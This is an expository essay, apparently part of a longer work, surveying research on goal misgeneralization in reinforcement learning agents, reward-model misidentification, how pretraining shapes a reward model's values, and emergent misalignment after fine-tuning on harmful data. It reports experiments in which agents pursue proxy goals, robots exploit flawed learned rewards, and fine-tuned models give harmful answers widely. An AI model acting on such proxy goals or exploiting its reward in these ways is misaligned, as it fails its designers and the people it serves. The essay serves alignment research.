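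The theorem treats features as given, but a network also has to extract "is better off" from its input. In the training scenes, it might use posture, tone of voice and signs of injury. A written description of a water policy contains none of these. So the network could have the right rule, in that its verdict depends on a feature that tracks welfare in every concrete scene, and still get no useful value for that feature from the text.

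Aaronson and colleagues extend the theorem to rules that depend on a few combinations of inputs rather than a few separate inputs. This is closer to how neural networks operate, since their first layer usually mixes the inputs. The condition then applies to the combinations the two rules use. It still concerns what the learned rule responds to, so cases that remove the concrete cues can violate it.

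### Simple for people and simple for networks

People and networks find some of the same concepts hard, such as parity rules. Neither is likely to choose an XOR rule when a single obvious feature fits the labels.

The features that are obvious to people may not be the ones a neural network learns most easily. Hermann and Lampinen cite earlier findings that people tend to classify objects by shape, while standard networks trained on a large collection of photographs tend to use texture. But the networks in their own experiments favored shape over texture, and small networks given suitable training can acquire a shape bias much as children do. Which features are easy for a learner depends on its design and its history. A newborn chick's inborn preferences usually lead it to its mother, but an untrained network has nothing comparable to make its easiest feature a useful one.

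The size principle differs more sharply from simplicity bias because it favors narrow concepts, which are often harder to learn. When a teacher picks examples that fit two concepts, each new example strengthens a person's preference for the narrower concept but doesn't change a network's preference.

Suppose a teacher chooses many scenes of people getting help, and everyone who is helped smiles. A person who follows the size principle will become increasingly confident in the narrow concept "is better off and smiles". A network trained to distinguish these scenes from ones with neither help nor smiles will probably learn just "smiles". If a swindler then empties the savings account of a smiling woman, the person's concept correctly classifies the scene as bad, while the network's classifies it as good. But the person's narrow concept may also fail on the water policy, where nobody is smiling.

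## What do reinforcement learning agents come to value when two goals earn the same reward?

A reinforcement learning agent that relies on the wrong feature may competently pursue the wrong goal, whereas a classifier that does so gives a wrong answer. The agent's failure is called goal misgeneralization, and the first experiments on it, in 2021 and 2022, mostly used simple games.

### A coin at the end of the level

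In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. The agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so it could not succeed by memorizing a route. In every level the coin stood at the far right, next to a wall, so getting the coin and getting to the end earned the same reward.

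The experimenters then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally passed the coin and ran to the end of the level. The coin may have had some influence, since the agent missed it less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible. The original training levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the end. When 2 percent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the failure became much rarer, and a larger share reduced it further.

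An agent that controlled a mouse in a maze failed in a similar way. During training the cheese was in the upper right corner, and when the cheese was later placed elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese anywhere in a larger region around the corner. These agents did better on mazes with the cheese in random places, but they still tended to go to the corner unless the region was quite large.

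In another game, an agent collected keys and earned rewards only for opening chests with them. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so keys were scarce. When keys outnumbered chests instead, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display.

### When the value function and the policy disagree

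The CoinRun agent had a policy, which chose actions, and a value function, which estimated future reward. The two shared most of a network. During training, the value function's estimates helped improve the policy by providing a baseline for judging whether an action had turned out better than expected. The policy did not use these estimates to choose actions.

Langosco and colleagues measured the value function's output on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The output was much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. This makes sense because in training the distance to the end of the level already predicted how soon the reward would come.

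The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The value function gave its highest output just to the left of the wall, where the coin used to be. But in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right. The value function had apparently learned "be next to the end wall", while the policy had learned "move right".

Someone who examined only the value function would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. So even if a learned evaluator assigns high value to the intended goal, an agent trained with its help may pursue something else. An agent that chose each action by comparing the values of its likely results would be less prone to this mismatch.

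### Color, shape and the green channel

In another maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the goal was a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so the agent could not rely on location to find it. The agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, which suggests that it had learned to seek a color rather than a shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined this result in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* by training over 1,000 agents and testing them in over 10 million episodes. They found a flaw in the original comparison. The game shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. After they redrew the objects and simplified the mazes, most agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

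The explanation lies in how computers store color. Each pixel has separate amounts of red, green and blue, and yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line by using the red channel alone or the green channel alone. Both methods always work in training, but they have different consequences in the tests:

| Channel the agent uses | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem |
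|---|---|---|
| Red | Both objects show up, so shape can matter | Only the gem shows up |
| Green | Only the gem shows up | Both objects show up, so shape can matter |

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training mazes. Given a choice between a green line and the yellow gem, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem. On a plain black background, agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one. An agent's choice in that test accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The channel therefore explains much, but not all, of the apparent preference for color. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well.

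This makes prediction difficult in two ways. First, an observer who asks whether the agent learned "yellow" or "line" is using human concepts, and neither may match what the agent detects. Second, the result of one training run may not hold for the next. Among 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If a behavior appears in one run out of 500, a researcher who does ten runs has a 98 percent chance of missing it, and would need about 1,500 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

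### Predicting preferences from training history

Average behavior may be easier to predict. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to find objects in mazes. Each agent trained on one goal, such as a red cross, or on one goal and then another. Some training mazes contained a second object that earned no reward. They then gave every agent 276 choices between two objects, including some objects with a color or shape that no agent had been trained to seek.

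Training did not require the agents to have consistent preferences between such objects, but their preferences were mostly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted about 90 percent of the clear preferences in held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than color, the reverse of the yellow-line result, but this depended on the particular shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly favored crosses over red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly favored red things and only weakly favored diamonds.

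Their model predicts these preferences from an agent's training history. It assumes that training on one object also raises the value of objects that are similar to it, as measured by the network. For an agent that starts with no preferences and trains on a single goal g, the value of another object x is

value(x) = value(g) × M(x, g) / M(g, g)

where M adds up the similarities between each feature of one object and each feature of the other. With the similarities that Brown and Young estimated, M is 12.57 for a red cross compared with itself, 8.65 for a black cross compared with a red one, and 3.66 for a red plus sign compared with a red cross. Training on a red cross should therefore give a black cross about 69 percent of the red cross's value and a red plus sign only 29 percent.

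The model uses 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. It correctly predicted the direction of 88 percent of clear preferences, or 79 percent on a measure that excludes episodes where the agent reached neither object. A version that used only each agent's last training goal got 77 percent on the first measure. When Brown and Young fitted the full model only to agents with one training stage, it also predicted agents with two stages fairly well.

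This is progress on prediction, but estimating the similarities requires many trained agents, much as the compression theory of simplicity requires researchers to measure how hard each feature is for a given network. The agents all had the same design. Brown and Young trained only one for each training history, so the results do not show how often changing the seed would make a prediction wrong.

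### Chop first, conserve later

Agents sometimes learn one goal and later replace it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) put an agent in a small grid world with up to ten trees and rewarded it for each tree it chopped. Trees grew back faster when more were standing, so the best strategy was to leave most of them alone. The agent learned continuously, and the experimenters never reset the world. They ran 256 copies of it at once.

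At first the agent moved randomly and rarely chopped anything. It then learned to chop trees wherever it found them, and its rewards rose until it had cleared nearly every tree in most copies. After that, it earned almost no reward for a long time. The agent next learned to leave the last one to three trees standing, and the forest began to recover. Eventually it mostly ignored trees when six or fewer remained and chopped them when there were seven or more. In a version where a bare world could not regrow any trees, the agent still chopped them all down and could never recover.

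*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a post about a discussion at a summer school, interprets this as a more complex goal replacing a simple one. It suggests that training tends to find simple goals because they constrain fewer of a network's parameters, so more parameter settings produce them. A commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than how simple the final result is.

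The tree experiment doesn't settle this, because the evidence for the two goals also arrived in that order. While the agent was bad at chopping, trees were rarely scarce, so almost any improvement in chopping brought more reward. Cases that favored restraint became common only after the agent chopped well enough to make trees scarce. One could also say that the agent's goal was always to collect reward from trees, and that it failed early on partly because it hadn't yet learned how forests regrow.

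The experiments by Brown and Young give clearer evidence that early training has lasting effects. Agents trained on one goal and then another still valued features of the first, even when the second goal had none of them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more strongly and learned less about the second goal's new feature. For example, an agent that already seeks red things has less need to learn about crosses when the next goal is a red cross.

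The two results are compatible. In the grid world, indiscriminate chopping reduced the agent's reward, so further training changed that behavior. In the mazes without extra objects, the first goal was absent during the second stage, so valuing it did not reduce the agent's reward. An early goal may therefore survive a lot of later training if that training never penalizes it.

### The mouse that went to neither

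One of the mouse agents does not fit well with a common account of these experiments, in which training rules out every goal that earns less than the maximum reward and inductive bias then determines which of the remaining goals the agent learns. This agent was trained with the cheese placed anywhere in a 5-by-5 region at the top right. A mouse that went to the corner and stopped there would usually miss the cheese, so "go to the corner" did not earn the maximum reward. If training had eliminated that goal, one might expect the mouse to go to the cheese wherever it was.

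In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested this agent on about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverged. It reached the cheese in about 71 percent of them. In many of the others it went to the corner, and in some to neither. An earlier post by the team, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, includes a maze where the agent got within three squares of the cheese and then left for the corner.

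Mini and colleagues predicted the mouse's choice with 82.4 percent accuracy from three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese in a straight line, and from the fork to the cheese along the path. The straight-line distance seemed to matter even after they accounted for the length of the path, although only the path affects how soon the mouse gets its reward. The statistics are somewhat uncertain, because a follow-up analysis by Peli Grietzer found strong evidence for only two of the four factors proposed in the earlier post, found weak evidence for a third, and concluded that the fourth was an artifact.

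The researchers also found 11 channels in the network, out of 128 at one stage of processing, whose activity followed the location of the cheese. When they replaced this activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the move changed in 11 percent. Setting just one of the 32,768 activation values at that stage could often send the mouse toward a chosen part of the maze. So the network represented where the cheese was, and this representation influenced its behavior, but other influences sometimes outweighed it.

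These results count against the idea that the agent must have learned one of the goals its designers would list. They don't refute the formal account of underdetermination, because the agent may have learned a fitting rule that nobody had thought to name. For example, "head for the upper right, and turn toward cheese when it is close" could succeed throughout training, and it would produce much of the odd behavior when the cheese is far away. But training can also leave several partial tendencies in a network, none of which would earn the full reward alone, and it is hard to predict how they will combine from a list of complete goals.

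It is not clear how general this is. The training region was large enough that the cheese's location mattered, but small enough that heading for the corner still helped. Placing the cheese in 25 squares scattered across the maze might have produced a mouse that nearly always found it. Another game from Shah, Varma and colleagues, in which agents collected apples for reward and shields for protection from monsters, also produced a mixed result. An agent trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting too many shields in longer games after the monsters were gone. It still collected apples, and its behavior fell between the intended goal and the most extreme unintended one. Agents trained on 100-step games had experienced periods without monsters and did not make this mistake.

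### Rewards learned from comparisons

In all these games, a programmer wrote the reward function. When a system instead learns its reward from comparisons, the reward itself can track a correlate of the intended goal, even before an agent is trained on it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in three simulated robot tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained small networks to predict which of two robot movements was better, then trained robots to maximize the networks' scores. The labels came from a known true reward instead of human judges, so the researchers could measure how well each robot did by that reward.

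| Task | Accuracy of the learned reward on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Each learned reward was trained on 52,326 comparisons, and each gave higher scores to the robot trained on it than to the much better robot trained on the true reward. So the robots had succeeded at maximizing the learned rewards, and they performed worse because those rewards were wrong.

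In the feeding task, the true reward favored a short distance between the spoon and the patient's mouth, and nearly all the training movements approached from the front. Suppose the spoon's position is measured in centimeters, with 0 at the mouth, positive numbers in front of it and negative numbers behind it. For positions in front, "a shorter distance is better" and "a lower number is better" rank every pair the same way. The network learned something close to the second rule, which scores a spoon 20 centimeters behind the mouth (−20) above one at the mouth (0), so the robot moved the spoon toward the back of the patient's head.

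Such cases were too rare in the comparisons to lower the measured accuracy much, but they became common once the robot trained for high scores. In the reaching task, fast movements happened to score slightly better in the training data, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin very fast.

Tien and colleagues found that removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching robot's performance. It didn't help with feeding, where the true reward also used the misleading input, the spoon's position. Errors in the labels lowered the robots' performance even when the reward network's accuracy on new comparisons stayed high. Hiding the food particles from the reward network reduced success at feeding from 97 to 4 percent, but a robot with the same limited view succeeded 99 percent of the time when it trained on the true reward.

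For scratching, more comparisons and larger networks did not solve the problem. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input indicating whether the robot had made a successful scratching movement. The network's other inputs already contained this information, but it had not learned to combine them. This supports the view that a reward network is more likely to track an intended concept when that concept is available as a feature. Reward models built on language models start with many more such features than these networks did.

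### Training on the levels with the most regret

Langosco and colleagues had found that a few diverging cases can correct an agent, but a designer may not know how many are enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proposed a way to make rare ones count for more. It uses regret, which is the difference between the best possible result on a level and the result the agent gets:

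regret(agent, level) = best achievable reward − reward the agent earns

Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1 percent of mazes, and a mouse that always goes to the corner loses 1 point in each of those. Its average loss is only 0.01 points, so training that aims for a high average score can leave this behavior unchanged. Now suppose a second program picks the mazes to try to maximize the mouse's regret, which here is the number of points it loses. The program will pick mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, and the mouse will lose 1 point every time.

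Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved versions of both claims. If levels where the goals diverge are rare enough compared with the error training tolerates, an agent can pursue the wrong goal and still count as approximately optimal. But an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible loses at most ε on average under any mixture of the available levels. The second result holds only if the level-picking program can find the worst levels and the reward is correct on them.

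When the cheese was usually in the corner of the maze, ordinary training failed until mazes where the two goals diverged made up about 10 percent of the total. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1 percent, and some at lower percentages. The share that ordinary training needs varies a lot by task. It was about 1 percent in a maze where the cheese usually sat on a dish, and 2 percent made a large difference in CoinRun.

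Real regret is hard to measure because the calculation requires the best possible result on each level. When the researchers supplied that result, the most flexible method, which also edits levels to create new ones, worked at every positive percentage tested. When the method had to estimate the best result from the agent's past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training on the game with keys and chests. Agents rarely did well by chance on the diverging levels of that game, so the estimates of how much better they could have done were too low.

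When no training level placed the cheese away from the corner, the methods had no diverging levels to emphasize. The method that edits levels could still succeed, but only when its edits could move the cheese out of the corner. Regret-based training therefore depends on constructing diverging cases and scoring them correctly. Both are easy for cheese in a maze but much harder for a policy that will give cleaner water to people not yet born.

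## How does pretraining change which concept a reward model tracks?

Engineers build a reward model from a language model that has already learned to predict text. This pretraining uses far more data than the later training on human preferences. Representing who is pleased, who is in danger and who is lying helps a network predict how a story or an argument will continue, so a pretrained network probably already represents many of the concepts that people use. Training on preference labels then mostly selects among these concepts instead of building new ones. The easiest concept for the network to learn is usually one close to what it already represents, even if that concept would be hard to compute from scratch.

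### How labels select a concept

A language model turns a text into a long list of numbers called activations. Imagine a reward model in which only the last step can learn. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. One activation is a if the people in a scene are better off and −a if they are worse off. Another is b if someone smiles and −b if nobody does. In every training scene the two have the same sign, so the labels fit both. If the weights start at zero, each training step changes them in proportion to the activations, so the ratio between them is always a to b. The score is then

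score = k × (a² × welfare + b² × smile)

where welfare and smile are each +1 or −1, and k is a positive number that grows during training.

Suppose this model scores the scene in which the woman smiles while a swindler empties her savings account. The score is −8k if a is 3 and b is 1, and +8k if a is 1 and b is 3. The training labels are the same in both cases, and only the strength of the two representations differs. Real training also changes the activations, so this is a simplification, but it shows how pretraining could determine which concept a reward model tracks when the labels fit both.

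Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested the influence of representations in a setting where they knew the right one. They pretrained 278 small language models, which differed only in their random seed, on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The cities appeared only as codes, so each model had to learn something like a map. They then fine-tuned each model, training it further on a smaller dataset, to give the angle between two lines connecting cities. In every fine-tuning example, the cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere.

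The typical model got 89 percent of new examples of this kind right, but on examples that mixed the two regions, the models scored between 7 and 50 percent. Pretraining error hardly predicted which models would do well on the mixed examples, since only 2 of the 27 models with the lowest pretraining error were among the 15 best.

When Yang and Park supplied the cities' true coordinates inside the network, accuracy on mixed examples rose from 17 to 90 percent. Shuffled coordinates left it at 17 percent. They also trained two poor models to imitate a good model's internal activations, and after fine-tuning these models scored 28 and 27 percent. Training them to imitate the good model's outputs did not help. The internal representation therefore caused the difference, and two models with nearly the same outputs could still learn different things from the same later examples.

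In another experiment, no pretraining statement linked a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. Fine-tuning on the missing relations did not join the two maps in any of 25 runs. If pretraining leaves a concept in separate pieces, joining them with later labels may be hard. However, the angle task has a right answer, so these experiments concern whether a model generalizes correctly, and it is less clear what counts as correct for a reward model's values.

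### The same puzzles for people and models

If pretraining supplies human concepts, a pretrained model should resolve ambiguous examples somewhat as people do. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, compared models with people on a test called AmbiBench. In each of its six tasks, the learner labels sentences X or Y according to one hidden feature, but every sentence also has a second feature that could explain the label. If "The duck is in the canyon" gets an X, for example, the reason could be the animal or the outdoor location. In another pair of tasks, the two features are whether the sentence mentions a religious leader and whether it uses "he" or "she". In the last pair, they are whether the sentence contains a proper noun and whether it contains a negation.

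One experiment varied the instructions given to people and models. Participants saw two labeled sentences that differed in both features, then labeled a third whose features pointed to different labels. Informative instructions named the relevant feature, while uninformative ones replaced its name with "category withheld". Each of the 84 people answered only one prompt, so that nobody could learn from earlier ones. Each model answered 720 prompts for each kind of instruction.

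With informative instructions, people were perfect on all but one task. Two OpenAI models trained with human feedback, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. The other models did poorly, including one with 175 billion parameters that had no such training. With uninformative instructions, people and many of the models got about half of the answers right, as they would by guessing. But people got negation right every time, without being told what to look for. Only eight or nine people would have seen that task, but the chance of eight people all guessing correctly is 1 in 256. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation is especially noticeable to people. The models showed no such preference.

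Another experiment used uninformative instructions but gave up to 20 examples, with the correct answer after each. The two features varied independently, so each example after the first had an even chance of showing which feature mattered, and after six examples there was a 1 in 32 chance that the task was still ambiguous. An ideal learner would soon have stopped making mistakes. Neither the 96 people nor any of the models did that well on average, but text-davinci-002 did significantly better than the people. The people may have been tired or distracted, and Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling the model superhuman.

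Large-scale pretraining was not enough for this. The 175-billion-parameter model did worse than a much smaller one from the same family, and human feedback made the smaller model worse while greatly improving the large one. When Tamkin and colleagues then fine-tuned the large model on just 272 prompts from four of the tasks, it caught up with text-davinci-002 on the two tasks left out. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied did not help. The model had apparently learned to look for whichever feature separates the examples. This general lesson is rather like the one people learn when several act-based rules lead them to expect another.

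These models are now several generations old, so their 2022 scores are weak evidence of current ability. The ambiguity is still easy to reproduce in ordinary work. In one example, a user shows a model two commands that create storage for customers with Japanese names, both on servers in Japan. The next customer has an American name, and the examples don't settle whether that customer's storage should also be in Japan. The model sometimes chose Japan and sometimes another region, and it switched region far more often for White American names than for Greek or Indian ones.

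### Sentiment or punctuation

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, studied which of two features a model follows when its examples fit both. They gave GPT-3 models 16 labeled texts in a prompt. For instance, the texts with one label might all be positive movie reviews, and those with the other label negative restaurant reviews. They then tested the models on 1,200 cases where the two features implied different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews. The models' weights did not change, so any preference for one feature came from earlier training.

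Each task had a standard feature, which is the one that researchers normally use the dataset to study, and several alternatives such as length, topic or punctuation. Averaged over the alternatives, the models followed the standard feature this often:

| Standard feature | davinci, without instruction training | text-davinci-002, with it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a review is positive | 89% | 97% |
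| Whether one sentence implies another | 32% | 66% |
| Whether the answer to a question is yes | 38% | 73% |
| Whether a comment is toxic | 46% | 46% |

Both models strongly preferred sentiment, following it in 98 and 99 percent of cases when it conflicted with the final punctuation mark. A network trained from scratch on 16 reviews would have had little chance of learning sentiment, though an exclamation mark is easy to detect. On the tasks about implication and questions, only the model with instruction training usually followed the standard feature. The model with only pretraining often relied on shallower cues, such as whether two sentences shared the same words.

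A strong preference can also persist despite contradictory examples. Si and colleagues replaced half of the examples with ones whose labels matched punctuation and contradicted sentiment. Text-davinci-002 still followed punctuation in only 2 percent of cases where the two disagreed. An explicit instruction to use punctuation raised this to about 15 percent, and explaining each example's label in terms of punctuation raised it to about 50 percent. But when the contradictory examples supported topic over sentiment, the same model followed topic in 99 percent of cases. It used evidence for a familiar kind of distinction much more readily than evidence for an odd one.

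This helps a designer who intends the model to learn the familiar distinction. A company that wanted to sort reviews by punctuation would have to work against the model's earlier training. Labels usually influence a model more when it learns by changing its weights, as reward models do, than when they appear in a prompt, so these percentages don't carry over directly to reward models.

### When only the pretraining seed differs

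The experiment in *Helping or Herding?* separates the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. The researchers pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times on human preferences to produce 25 reward models. They repeated this at three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The reward models performed about equally well on familiar data. At the largest size, they predicted people's choices between summaries with an average accuracy of 71.4 percent and a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

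The reward models agreed less when they had to select an answer. Given 16 answers to the same request, two reward models with different pretraining seeds gave the highest score to different answers more than half the time. Reward models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more and shared more mistakes. They tended to overrate each other's top-scoring answers, which models from other seeds scored significantly lower. Larger models showed the same gap.

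The difference grew when the researchers used a reward model to train a language model. *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, an earlier account of this work by Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues, describes the resulting language models as heavily influenced by the reward model's pretraining seed. Nobody chooses that seed for the values it produces, and two companies could follow the same training procedure with the same judges and still reward different answers.

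Some disagreement between reward models arises after pretraining. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models from one base model on the same preference data, and the models gave different scores to the same answers. The paper attributes the differences to limited data and randomness in training.

Some errors also appeared with every seed. In *Helping or Herding?*, systems trained for good summaries became wordy, systems trained for factual summaries became too brief, and assistants trained to be helpful overused stock formats. Averaging several reward models did not remove these errors, because all the models made similar ones. When a feature correlates strongly with the preferences in the data, every reward model can learn to track it. Pretraining has more influence where the data do less to determine which concept a model tracks.

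### "Love" or "Freedom"

Changing the base model, the pretrained model from which developers build a reward model, can shift the reward model's values in a consistent direction, whereas changing the seed has an unpredictable effect. Christian and colleagues first noticed this in 2025 with two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. One was built from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When the two models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama model to versions of "Freedom".

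They found this with exhaustive token search. A token is a word or piece of a word, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. The researcher chooses a question, has the reward model score every token in the vocabulary as an answer, and ranks the tokens by score. Because the search covers every one-token answer, it is certain to find the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. Searching all longer answers is impractical, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token answers. Christian and colleagues used approximate searches for longer answers and found similar patterns.

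*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that compared ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. It used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. It also used word lists that psychologists had sorted into two broad concerns. Agency covers individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and communion covers relationships ("love", "friends").

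On the question about the best thing, Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma reward models did, and Gemma reward models ranked communion words higher. On the question about the worst thing, both differences reversed. A model might rank a word highly just because it is common or fits the format, but that would raise the word's rank on both questions, so it wouldn't explain the reversal. The models also differed on words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, but those differences ran in the same direction on both questions, so they are weaker evidence about values.

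The labels "Love" and "Freedom" somewhat exaggerate the contrast. On average, a Gemma reward model's top ten answers included five communion words and no agency words. A Llama reward model's top ten included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so it also favored communion there. The average difference between the families was moderate.

### Tracing the preference to the base model

Christian and colleagues looked for the same difference in the language models themselves, which give each possible next token a probability. When asked about the best thing, Llama ranked agency words higher than Gemma did, and Gemma ranked communion words higher than Llama did. This was true of both the pretrained versions and the versions trained to follow instructions, so the difference existed before any reward model training.

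They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward in its own right. In theory, training a language model on a reward raises the probability of each answer by a factor that depends on its reward. One can therefore work backward and ask what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. The logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities gives the answer, but it also gives huge values to junk tokens that neither model would ever use. The researchers reduced their influence by weighting the ratio:

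score = ½ (p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

where p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.4, the score is about 0.35. If p is one in a billion and q is one in a million, the ratio is much larger, but the score is only about 0.000003.

For a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, "Freedom" scored highest among more than 85,000 tokens, and only a formatting mark scored lower than "Love". "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model. These models ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally increased with model size. To check the method, Christian and colleagues trained a version of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty", and the formula ranked all ten highest.

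This evidence suggests that the base model affects which concept a reward model tracks, but it does not show which feature of the base model causes the effect, because Llama and Gemma differ in training text, design and vocabulary, and the study did not vary these separately.

### How many preferences remove the difference

The ten reward models came from several developers, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, and used the same settings and preference data for both. One dataset had about 77,000 comparisons, and they took samples of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 from another. They saved each model after every 1,000 training steps and ranked its vocabulary again.

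On the set of 77,000, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first few checkpoints. The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, with a gap remaining. The models had moved toward each other, with the Gemma model raising its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama model for communion words such as "families". The source of the data made little difference, but the quantity mattered, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to make the gap small.

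Other models kept a gap despite this much data. Christian and colleagues trained reward models on Alibaba's Qwen models, which favored communion even more than Gemma did. Qwen's gap did not narrow during training on the 77,000 comparisons and may have widened, and it was still there after training on about 100,000. Reward models that other researchers had built from Llama and Gemma, with more than 630,000 comparisons, also differed strikingly. Their training method preserves the base model's ability to write text, which could have preserved its preferences too. So a lot of data does not guarantee agreement, but this result doesn't show how much of the base model's preferences an ordinary reward model would retain after 630,000 comparisons.

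The 100,000 figure comes from one pair of small models, one pair of value dimensions and, in the training runs, one question about the greatest thing ever, so it does not establish a general threshold. Preference data mostly compare answers to everyday requests, which seldom require a choice between love and freedom. The compression theory of simplicity bias would suggest that it takes many labels to change how a model treats a distinction when each label bears on it only weakly. A hundred comparisons aimed directly at the distinction might have more effect than thousands of ordinary ones, though this experiment did not test that.

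### Bad advice that spreads

Fine-tuning chat models on harmful examples also shows that pretraining leaves them more likely to learn some concepts than others. When developers fine-tune a model on a narrow kind of harmful answer, such as code with security holes, it sometimes starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The examples fit both a narrow concept, such as "write insecure code", and a general one, such as "give harmful answers". Surprisingly, models often learn something close to the general one.

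Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that Anna Soligo and colleagues found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. A preference for simple rules could explain this, because the narrow rule needs an extra condition. The general rule adds little complexity if pretraining has already given the network a compact representation of harmfulness. The size principle would favor the narrow rule instead.

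Zhang and colleagues tried several learning rate schedules when training on risky financial advice, but none produced a model that learned the advice equally well while giving substantially better answers elsewhere. Before fine-tuning, they also recorded the model's activations on each test question, without any answer, and used them to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterward. The predictions accounted for 20 to 50 percent of the variation between questions, on sets of 320 harmful requests and 1,414 ordinary questions. The effect of fine-tuning also differed with the dataset, so the model's starting point cannot fully explain it.

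Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, predicted the effect with a simpler measure. They averaged the model's activations on the training questions before fine-tuning, then measured how far the activations for each of 822 test questions were from that average. Questions closer to the training data received more harmful answers after fine-tuning. Over 12 combinations of models and datasets, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Before fine-tuning, it was only −0.07. The −0.73 figure is for averages over groups of up to 20 questions and for the best layer of each network, so predictions for single questions would be less accurate.

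Evidence from Li and colleagues suggests that "give harmful answers" is too broad a description of what the models learned. When they rewrote datasets of advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same, the rate of harmful answers fell by about half on average. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice shifted the activations in a direction similar to that from bad financial advice, but not to that from insecure code. In one model, removing the direction learned from medical advice reduced the rate of harmful answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, while removing the direction learned from insecure code raised it to 15.3 percent. If every dataset activated the same concept of evil, both removals should have reduced the rate.

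*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a further reason for caution. It reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to small features of the data. A few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, until the researchers noticed that length correlated with whether an answer was good or bad. After they removed this correlation, the rapid cure largely disappeared.

So a narrow set of labels can have broad effects, and where those effects appear depends partly on which examples the base model represents as similar. A person would see two pieces of harmful advice as alike because both are harmful, but the network may represent them differently because one looks like code. These experiments used models that write answers, and a reward model trained on flawed preferences might behave differently.

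### What comes with the borrowed concepts

Pretraining helps mainly because it may give the reward model the intended concept in the first place. A reward model pretrained on text about public health can connect a policy for cleaner water with people being better off, even though the description mentions no faces or smiles. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) partly supports this optimism. It tested reward models built on an early Llama model, using 69 pairs of training and test data that differed in some way. The reward models generalized remarkably well even when the training and test data were extremely different.

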